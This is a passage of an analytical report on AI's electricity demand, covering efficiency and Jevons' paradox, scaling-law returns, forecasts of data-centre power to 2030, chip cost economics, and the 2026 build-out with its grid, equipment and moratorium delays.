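Both rows fit the observed 50% rise in electricity use. In the top row, efficiency caused all of the growth, so AI used more electricity than it would have without the gain, which is Jevons' paradox. In the bottom row, demand would have tripled anyway, in line with the number of users. The extra work that efficiency prompted cancelled less than half of the saving, so AI used half the electricity it would have used without the gain.

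The bottom row may overstate the benefit of efficiency, because low costs caused part of the growth in users. Few companies could give a chatbot away to hundreds of millions of people if each answer took ten times the energy and hardware. The middle row best describes a year in which chip supply is limited and every chip runs at capacity. Greater efficiency then increases the work the chips do but barely changes the electricity they use. Over several years, efficiency can increase electricity use, because companies earn more from chips that do more work and so have a reason to order more of them.

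The growth in training computation appears to come more from larger budgets than from cheaper computing. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, spending per leading model is rising 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar is rising 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in computation. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets therefore account for roughly three-quarters of that growth and cheaper computing for one quarter. Cheaper computing may have encouraged companies to increase their budgets, but they also had a more direct reason to do so, because larger runs had kept producing better models.

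EPRI uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to test whether greater efficiency reduces demand. In early 2025, DeepSeek drew attention for training competitive models with about a tenth of the usual computation, and some observers expected demand for chips to fall. Instead, every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year. This suggests that efficiency doesn't automatically reduce spending, but it is weak evidence that efficiency raised spending, because companies plan budgets of that size months ahead.

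A cleaner test would compare similar customers who faced different prices for the same model, and measure how much more they used when the price fell. It would also have to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of more capable models, because much of the recent growth is in agent work that earlier models couldn't do at any price.

### The case that brute force has diminishing returns

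Developers keep enlarging their models because of scaling laws, which relate a model's computation to its errors in predicting text. EPRI notes that these laws have held over many orders of magnitude. Under them, each improvement takes more computation than the last. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the error, called the loss, is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Reducing the loss by 10% then takes about eight times the computation, and halving it takes about a million times (2²⁰).

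The same year, Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that progress along these lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. They reasoned from statistical theory that halving a model's error requires at least four times as much data. A model trained on four times the data also needs about four times as many weights, and computation is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the number of weights, so it grows at least 16-fold. In general, improving performance by a factor of k takes at least k⁴ times the computation.

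In published results, the computation needed for better performance grew faster than in theory. For ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, a 2021 article by the same researchers estimated that computation rose with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the errors would take more than 500 times the computation. They calculated that a system with a 5% error rate would cost about $100 billion to train, and concluded that progress would have to come from more efficient methods.

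In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies a similar argument to language models. He asks how AI could improve so quickly when the scaling laws show such poor returns, with a million times as much computation needed to halve the loss. His later essays extend the point to reasoning models, whose scores tend to rise by equal steps each time the computation is multiplied by the same factor. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he finds that training a model to reason brings even poorer returns than letting it reason for longer.

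The arithmetic in these arguments is sound, but diminishing returns in a score don't establish diminishing returns in usefulness. Loss is an average over all text, most of which is easy to predict, so a small reduction can separate a model that fails at a task from one that succeeds. On ImageNet, by contrast, the last few percent of errors may measure very little because some of the test labels are wrong.

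### What happened after 2020

Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would keep requiring much more computation. In the little under five years between GPT-3 and Grok 3, training computation rose about 1,100-fold and training power about 23-fold. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and the newer estimate is 3.5-fold a year. Energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of the models in the 2024 study.

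Their conclusion that this path was unsustainable has held up less well. Spending $100 billion to train a model to label photographs would still make no sense, but EPRI reports that the industry now invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Companies could justify spending more as the models became more capable. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, researchers acknowledged using AI in a quarter of new mathematics preprints and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%.

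ImageNet results allow a small test of the ninth-power rule. Google's Noisy Student model of 2019 had an error rate of 11.6%, and its CoCa model of 2022 had 9.0%. Under the rule, this improvement should have taken nearly ten times the computation. By Epoch AI's estimates it took 2.8 times as much, which happens to match the theoretical fourth power. One pair of models can't settle the exponent, but it shows how better methods can reduce the computation needed below what a curve fitted to past results predicts.

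Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score has risen steadily, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Training computation grew exponentially over the same period, so each additional point took more computation than the one before. The index is a poor guide to practical value, because a point near the top may matter far more to users than one near the bottom.

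The energy needed to train the best model can rise even as the energy needed to reach any fixed ability falls. Suppose better methods cut the computation for a given ability threefold a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year. The energy to train a model with that ability then falls 4.2-fold a year, and after three years it is about 1/74 of what it was. If developers meanwhile increase the computation in their largest run fivefold a year to gain new abilities, the energy of that run rises 3.6-fold a year, or about 46-fold in three years.

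Three models released within seven months show both gains in efficiency and growth in power use. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which drew about 22 megawatts during training. In December DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on benchmarks after training on about 2.7 megawatts, an eighth as much. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, whose training drew five times as much power as Llama's.

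## Forecasts and cost models of AI's demand for power

Published forecasts of AI's electricity use in 2030 differ severalfold. Some extend recent growth rates to estimate what companies would demand if nothing constrained them. Others try to allow for what suppliers can deliver. The forecasts also use different measures: the computation in one training run, gigawatts of capacity, or terawatt-hours consumed in a year.

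### Forecasts for one training run

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for the server and building (Epoch AI's newer estimate is 22 megawatts). Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's training run, or 6 gigawatts.

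Epoch AI estimated the supply separately. It started from 40 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. The inputs are uncertain, so the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 gigawatts. Epoch AI made similar estimates for three other possible limits.

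| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, using sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Unavoidable delays between steps of the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would become the limit before chips did. It didn't predict that any company would pay for such a run.

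In the August 2025 forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI, computation grows 4.2-fold a year, partly offset by efficiency gains of 33–52% a year and training runs that get 10–20% longer each year. The power needed for the largest run therefore grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. The forecast leaves out limits on supply, and EPRI says it isn't clear that a 10-gigawatt run will be possible by 2030.

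### Forecasts for AI and for all data centres

For AI as a whole, EPRI started from 10 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2025 and assumed that half was in the United States. Growth in installed computing power, adjusted for efficiency, suggested that capacity would rise 64% a year. Estimates of chip production suggested 70%, and growth in technology companies' spending suggested 40%. All three methods give 50 gigawatts or more for US AI by 2030. A more cautious forecast, in which spending grows only 5% a year, gives 30 gigawatts.

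Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (December 2025) estimated that US AI would need 30 to 80 gigawatts in 2030 and used 100 gigawatts as an aggressive assumption. By July 2026, Ostrovsky was giving 100 gigawatts as the result if the trend continued.

The IEA expects electricity consumption by the world's data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and consumption by AI-focused ones to rise from 155 to 465, according to the breakdown in Our World in Data. Unlike the trend-based forecasts, this one allows for shortages of chips and electrical equipment, which the IEA says make faster growth before 2030 less likely. The agency sees more potential for consumption to exceed its forecast after that. *Ny prognos* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the IEA's November outlook puts consumption at about 1,000 terawatt-hours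 by the end of the decade.

Two US forecasts show how much estimates depend on their assumptions. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts data-centre projects and assumes that some share of them will open. In its low scenario, most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030, and data centres use 9% of US electricity, compared with 17% in the high scenario. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) uses equipment shipments to estimate a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, gives the laboratory's central estimate as 11.8% of US electricity, which works out at roughly 650 terawatt-hours.

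The laboratory also changed its assumptions one at a time. Assuming higher shipments of AI chips raised the total only to 664 terawatt-hours, while assuming that AI servers run harder and use more power when idle raised it to 782. How companies use their chips may therefore affect electricity use as much as how many they buy.

Forecasts for 2035 are even further apart. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 terawatt-hours, or 7% of the world's electricity, while Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) puts their share at 4%. The difference is about 1,000 terawatt-hours, as much as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

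### The same forecasts in the same units

To compare capacity with consumption, multiply it by the share in use on average:

terawatt-hours a year = gigawatts of capacity × 8.76 × average share of capacity in use

The table assumes 70% for AI, a figure that EPRI's August 2025 paper also uses. All entries are for 2030.

| Forecast | What it covers | As published | Average draw | Energy in the year |
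|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | AI, US | 30 GW | 21 GW | 184 TWh |
| EPRI, August 2025 | AI, US | over 50 GW | over 35 GW | over 307 TWh |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | AI, US | 100 GW | 70 GW | 613 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused centres, world | 465 TWh | 53 GW | 465 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres, world | 950 TWh | 108 GW | 950 TWh |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026 | All data centres, US | 521–843 TWh | 59–96 GW | 521–843 TWh |

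The scenarios in EPRI (2026) put US data centres at 45 to 94 gigawatts in 2030. The upper figure must be roughly an average draw rather than capacity, because a constant draw of 94 gigawatts would use 823 terawatt-hours in a year, close to the 793 that Mytton lists for the same scenario. The EPRI figure covers every kind of data centre, whereas Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts appears to be the maximum draw of AI centres alone.

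Converting the forecasts to the same unit removes some of the disagreement. The IEA's 465 terawatt-hours correspond to about 76 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide. If the United States has between half and three quarters of that capacity, its share is 38 to 57 gigawatts, which is in line with EPRI's August 2025 forecast and about half of Ostrovsky's figure.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether growth will slow down. For AI-focused centres to triple their consumption in five years, it has to grow by 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If it kept growing by 50%, it would pass the IEA's 2030 figure in 2028. Early signs for 2026 don't show a slowdown: the research firm Gartner, as Tom's Hardware reports, expects electricity use by AI servers to rise 84% this year, from 95 to 175 terawatt-hours. (Gartner's figure for 2025 is lower than the IEA's, probably in part because it covers only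 the servers.)

A single training run is a small part of these totals. A run that drew six gigawatts for 216 days, three times as long as Llama's training, would use 31 terawatt-hours. That is a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training took, but only 7% of what the IEA expects AI-focused centres to use in 2030.

### How the older forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI capacity have been too low so far. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that US AI capacity would grow 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which would have given about 8 gigawatts, including cooling, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold worldwide by then would have taken about 30 gigawatts. With half to three quarters of those chips in the United States, the US total was 15 to 23 gigawatts, two to three times the forecast.

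EPRI's August 2025 forecast also soon proved too low. Growth of 64% from 10 gigawatts would have given about 16 gigawatts worldwide after a year, little more than half of the later estimate of 30. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the later estimate includes chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on and allows more for servers and cooling. But the higher starting point explains most of the change in the forecasts. If 30 gigawatts grows by the same 64% a year for four years, it reaches 217 gigawatts, and half of that is close to Ostrovsky's 100 for the United States.

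The IEA's April 2025 forecast did better over its first year. Electricity use by all data centres rose 17% in 2025, in line with the forecast. One year is a weak test, especially since ordinary data centres, whose electricity use grows slowly, made up two-thirds of the total.

The forecasts for training runs are harder to check, because developers no longer disclose enough about their largest models. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025 takes a 400-fold increase, or about 3.3-fold a year for five years, which is slower than the recent trend. Power at the largest single site has grown 2.3-fold a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range for training runs. So the 2024 forecast for training is still on course, though a large site doesn't have to use all its power for one run.

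Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made one of the boldest forecasts. In 2025 it expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Capacity was between 15 and 23 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 30–50% a year to reach 50 by the end of 2028. That rate no longer looks extreme. Anthropic had a reason to choose a high number, because it was urging the government to make power easier to get, but its forecast has so far held up better than the cautious ones.

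### The electricity bill of one chip

Whether AI companies can get this much power depends partly on what they can pay for it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the figures needed to calculate the yearly cost of one Nvidia GB200 chip. A rack of 72 costs about $3 million, or $41,700 per chip, including its share of the server. Each chip accounts for about 2.7 kilowatts of the data centre's power. The building and its electrical and cooling equipment cost roughly $24,500 per chip.

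The table spreads the cost of the hardware over five years and the cost of the building over 15, and excludes interest. It assumes that the chip runs at full power all year and that electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI used for data centres in 2024.

| Yearly cost of one chip | At 8.7 cents | At 17.4 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server | $8,300 | $8,300 |
| Building | $1,600 | $1,600 |
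| Electricity | $2,100 | $4,200 |
| Total | $12,000 | $14,100 |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total by about 17%. A company that expects to earn far more than $12,000 a year from the chip would dislike the increase but would have no reason to stop building because of it.

In its December 2025 article, Epoch AI says that chips cost about ten times as much as power, whereas the ratio here is four. A company could reach a ratio of ten by paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and running its chips at 70% of full power, and doubling the power price would then raise total costs by only about 8%. The argument holds at either ratio but is weaker at the lower one. Epoch AI adds that power would still cost substantially less than chips if its price tripled. Tripling the price from 8.7 cents would bring the power bill to about $6,200, three quarters of the cost of the chip and server.

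Electricity's share could also grow. In 2024 Epoch AI expected computing power per dollar to improve faster than computing power per watt, so that each dollar spent on chips in 2030 would need twice as much electricity. More recent rates of improvement are closer together, at 1.49-fold a year per dollar and 1.4-fold a year per watt, and imply that the electricity needed per dollar of chips rises by about 6% a year.

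Waiting for power costs a company much more than the electricity it would have used in that time. If it has bought chips that last five years, a three-month wait wastes about $2,100 of each chip's value, as much as a year's electricity for the chip. The company would break even if it paid double for electricity throughout the first year to start three months sooner. This is why companies buy small gas turbines derived from jet engines. These can cost over 50% more than large, efficient gas plants, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for the large plants.

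### How much supply money could unlock

Epoch AI concludes in a December article that power shortages will delay US data centres by months but not years. It argues that American power generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, so the country has hardly tried to expand it. Two of the three largest turbine makers plan to build more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by 2030. Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add another 200 gigawatts in five years, but that might support only 40 gigawatts of data centres because solar panels don't generate power continuously.

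The gas figure covers the whole world, and American customers provide only 20–40% of the manufacturers' revenue. If 30% of the turbines went to the United States, the country would get 60 gigawatts of capacity. Grid planners would count on about 48 of those gigawatts at peak demand, and AI companies would have to compete with other customers for them. Gas and solar could therefore fall short of 100 gigawatts for AI unless AI companies outbid other buyers or manufacturers expand further.

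Flexible demand could fill much of the gap. To free the 76 gigawatts estimated by Norris and colleagues (2025), described earlier, data centres would have to give up 0.25% of their yearly energy, or 22 hours' worth. They would do this by cutting their load by an average of roughly a quarter over about 85 hours. Giving up 1% would free 126 gigawatts.

The lost computing time costs only about $25 a year for the chip in the table, or 0.25% of the yearly cost of hardware and building. It is harder to make a promise to cut demand reliable enough for a grid operator to depend on during a heatwave. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that utilities still plan for the worst case, so a data centre that would cut its use at peak times may get no credit for it. Google has agreed to reduce demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, but data-centre companies objected when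 PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a scheme that could have become mandatory.

The 76-gigawatt figure also comes from a national estimate of spare capacity, but a new data centre still needs a power line with enough capacity to supply it. Epoch AI warns that nobody has tried flexible demand at close to 100 gigawatts.

### Training across many sites

Very large training runs are also hard to site, because few places can supply several gigawatts to one campus. Epoch AI's article on decentralised training describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect the sites in a ring.

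Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of each batch of training text. The sites would then exchange and combine the adjustments they had calculated, and update their copies before starting the next batch. In Epoch AI's example, a model with 72 trillion weights trains for about 100 days. Each batch takes nearly five seconds to process and the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, so training would take at most 5% longer than on one campus.

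That speed requires links that carry 6 million gigabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and more than $150 billion for the servers.

The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the 2024 target for 2030. On the same hardware, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 216 days would need about 19 gigawatts. The earlier estimate of 6 gigawatts therefore still depends on chips becoming about three times as efficient.

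Spreading a run across several sites makes it easier to find power but doesn't reduce the total needed. Many of the plants have spare capacity because they run only at peak times, so the data centres would probably have to cut their use when the grid needed that capacity. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available. It also expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get them, because more sites mean more permits, more equipment that can fail and more complicated software.

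### When money doesn't buy speed

The cost argument shows that AI companies would pay more for power, but paying more doesn't immediately get a turbine or a transmission line built. If factories can deliver only so many turbines in a year, an AI company that bids high gets one that would have gone to another customer. Outbidding others solves the problem for one company, and perhaps for the whole AI industry while its share of orders is small, but it works less well when the industry wants 100 gigawatts.

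Rystad Energy reports that turbine makers' order books are full for three years. Epoch AI acknowledged in a 2024 study that slow grid connections, transmission lines and transformers might hold back supply "even with substantial financial investments". Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centres. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes a "severe near-term supply crunch".

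Generating power on site avoids only part of the wait. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even the high figure is about a quarter of Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts.

The price argument is therefore stronger over five years or more, when high prices can pay for new factories and lines, than over the next two or three, when most of the equipment that will arrive is already on order. "Months but not years" may be right for a company willing to pay almost anything for a particular site but too optimistic for the industry as a whole.

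### The risk of building too much

Some energy analysts argue instead that forecasts exaggerate demand, and that utilities may build plants and lines for data centres that never open. A gas plant can run for decades, while an AI company may change its plans within a year. If the company leaves, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the plant.

There is good evidence that developers request more power than they will use. The IEA notes that they often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. Stenlund reports that in Texas, Virginia, Finland and the United Kingdom, the data centres waiting for a connection would together draw more than the whole grid's current peak demand. EPRI advises treating announced capacity as an indicator of the project pipeline rather than a forecast of peak demand. Rystad Energy expects that over half of the announced capacity will not exist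 by 2035.

Rystad Energy, however, attributes the projects that won't happen to grid queues, equipment and permits. Its estimate therefore supports the case for a supply shortage just as well, and doesn't show that companies lack the desire to build. Forecasts that start from chip sales also avoid inflated requests, since a company may ask several utilities for the same gigawatt but has little reason to buy more chips than it needs.

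Efficiency is another reason to expect less demand. Mytton is sceptical of the highest scenarios because, in the past, the incentive to cut costs eventually restrained data centres' electricity use. In the 2010s, companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres, and electricity consumption grew much more slowly than computing use. But Mytton points out that AI companies already use efficient data centres, so they can't repeat that gain.

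The claim that demand is overstated looks weak so far for the industry as a whole, because AI capacity has outgrown the forecasts of 2024 and 2025. The claim is stronger for individual utilities, which can lose a customer even while national demand rises quickly. A region could also have too little power in 2027 and too much in 2035. Regulators can reduce the risk by requiring developers to guarantee payment for the power they request, backed by a bond or insurance. The price of that insurance would reflect how likely insurers think the developer is to default.

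## What has been built, delayed and blocked

In 2026 companies opened the largest AI data centres yet, while a record number of other projects stalled. By late November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI sites, most of them in the United States, with capacity for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

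### How much is running

Epoch AI based its estimate of 30 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025 on chip sales. It multiplied the number of chips by their maximum power, which gives about 12 gigawatts, and then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. That multiplier is based on one type of Nvidia server. The notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* put total power at roughly twice that of the chips, which would lower the estimate to 24 gigawatts. Both figures include chips that buyers had received but not yet switched on.

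The world's AI power capacity in late 2026 can only be estimated roughly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the sites it tracked in September held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the 99 sites now on its list have the same share of the power capacity, the world total is about 46 gigawatts. The total could be lower, because the list has grown and its share has probably risen, or higher, because untracked sites may have older chips that need more power for the same work. Data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity, so 46 gigawatts of capacity would mean an average draw of 28 to 37 gigawatts.

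The growth is easier to follow at single sites. The table combines Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centre at each date with its November updates. IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
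| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |

Both Colossus sites belong to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The first and last rows alone give a doubling time of nearly twelve months, slightly longer than the ten months Epoch AI calculated in September.

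### Estimating power from satellite images

Companies rarely publish a site's power, so Epoch AI estimates it. Its researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, then buy or download satellite images. The images show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs, and which cooling equipment they install. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI identified a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each as air-cooled chillers.

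Cooling equipment helps researchers estimate a site's power capacity because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. If a site has 150 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, its computers can draw at most about 300 megawatts, or less if the operator keeps some chillers as spares. When researchers know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip. This method is more reliable, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that the information is harder to get.

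Epoch AI reckons that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2 that gives a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts, so its lead over New Carlisle is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

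On 27 November the US government's energy statistics agency proposed an annual survey of every data centre of at least 1 megawatt, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports. The survey would replace estimates of electricity use with figures from about 1,400 respondents.

### Five sites due in 2026

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed five sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt of total power in 2026, with the expected month for each. The last column below adds 20–40% for overhead, the range Epoch AI usually allows.

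| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | IT power, early 2026 | IT power, late November | Total, late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 626 MW | 1,037 MW | 1,240–1,450 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 239 MW | 1,246 MW | 1,500–1,740 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March | 321 MW | 636 MW | 760–890 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 339 MW | 676 MW | 810–950 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 211 MW | 824 MW | 990–1,150 MW |

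New Carlisle passed the mark by late March, about two months late at most, and Colossus 2 by mid-June. Abilene has probably passed it too. The Microsoft and Meta sites probably hadn't by late November, eight months after the expected date for Microsoft's and six months after Meta's, though Epoch AI had called Microsoft's a borderline case. Some of the shortfall may come from revised estimates rather than late construction.

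Even so, the five sites together added 2.7 gigawatts of IT power in about ten months, multiplying their capacity by 2.5. Delays at the largest projects have so far lasted months.

### Where "half delayed" comes from

News reports in 2026 often said that half of the US data centres planned for that year were late. The claim traces back to a Bloomberg feature of 1 April about America's dependence on imported Chinese electrical equipment. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) credits Bloomberg with finding that developers planned 12 gigawatts of campuses for 2026 and had started building only a third.

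As the claim spread, it grew from one year's capacity to the whole US pipeline. In June, *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) said, without giving a source, that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts already faced delays or cancellations. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) said that up to half "could be delayed". By the end of August, *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* (Raman, 2026) was citing the Economic Times' account of a Bloomberg analysis, according to which up to half of all planned US projects were at risk.

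For 2026 alone, "half" may be too low. The sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so few large campuses that were still empty land in April could open by December. The five sites in the table added 3.2 to 3.8 gigawatts including overhead, about 30% of the 12 gigawatts planned nationally. But the original schedules were often optimistic, and a project that misses its date may still open a year later.

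Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres over 100 megawatts, and that half of those built will reach their planned power. It concludes that a quarter of the planned power will be used. That figure should be somewhat higher, because a data centre that falls short of its plan still uses some electricity.

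*Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly equalled the total for all of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. The two sums cover different things, so the lower third-quarter figure doesn't show that the problem eased.

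### Grid queues, transformers and turbines

Before a grid operator connects a large customer or power plant, it simulates how the connection would affect the grid at peak demand. It then works out which lines and other equipment need upgrading and what that would cost. If a project drops out of the queue, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. The median power plant waited 55 months for a connection in 2023, up from under 20 in 2005.

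Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue. In Texas, those seeking a connection in October 2025 would have drawn 143.5 gigawatts, while the whole grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. According to Raman, data centres in the queue totalled more than 420 gigawatts by August 2026. Most of these requests must be speculative or duplicates, but they still slow down the serious ones. In Ohio, according to Kennedy, the utility AEP stopped accepting new data-centre connections because its grid couldn't carry the load.

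A connected site also needs transformers, which lower the voltage from power lines to a level buildings can use. Kennedy puts the wait for them at four to five years, up from two to two and a half before the AI boom, and Horton reports five years or more for high-voltage models. Horton also reports that large gas turbines now often take more than five years. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a figure of three to four years for a large gas plant. The IEA found that turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

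Chips and money limited the industry less directly. The memory shortage restricts chip production, but it doesn't explain why a particular campus has no substation. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It could become one, since capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

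Electrical equipment and grid connections are therefore the best-supported explanation for the delays in 2026. The reports behind the "half delayed" figure name these causes, and Raman adds public opposition, but none gives the number of gigawatts each cause delayed. If power were the only bottleneck, unused chips would be piling up in warehouses. Epoch AI's sales data can't show whether this is happening, because Epoch AI counts chips as soon as buyers can install them.

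### Moratoriums and local opposition

In mid-July 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers "hyperscale" sites, the largest kind, and should last a year. The state will use the time to study how these sites affect energy demand. It also plans to make data centres pay more for electricity or supply their own. Korolov counts similar moratoriums in 127 other US jurisdictions. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts.

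The reach of New York's moratorium is still unclear. In early December the state had not decided whether the moratorium applied to a 500-megawatt project near the land of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, which summarises a *Guardian* report. The tribe and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were fighting the project in court.

Public opposition has grown quickly. Korolov cites a survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data-centre construction in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. A Pew poll found that 54% of US adults thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

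State officials have now also sought to delay very large projects. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) reports that in November, the Australian state of Queensland told a local council to wait 60 business days before deciding on a 1.44-gigawatt campus for Anthropic. Arizona's attorney general asked Cochise County to postpone a vote on a 6-gigawatt campus proposed by SpaceX. The company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades for the project, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

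These disputes probably explain little of the delay that Bloomberg found in April, three months before New York acted. A moratorium mainly stops projects that haven't begun construction, so it will start to affect capacity in about 2028.

### Gas on site, batteries, solar power and orbit

Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate their own electricity. When xAI's first Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power.

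According to the IEA, a data centre powered by on-site gas needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its rated demand, partly because its demand can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. A 500-megawatt site therefore needs 650 to 850 megawatts of generators. Developers have to buy the extra generators while turbines are already in short supply, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power large numbers of data centres.

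Better Data Center Project, a campaign group, counts 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas plants in *How AI is powered* (2026). The 15 to 27 gigawatts that the IEA expects by 2030 would be 8–15% of that total. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects that the IEA tracked by satellite. Cleanview, which also tracks these projects, relies on air-quality permits because they often list the exact turbine models, which press releases may omit.

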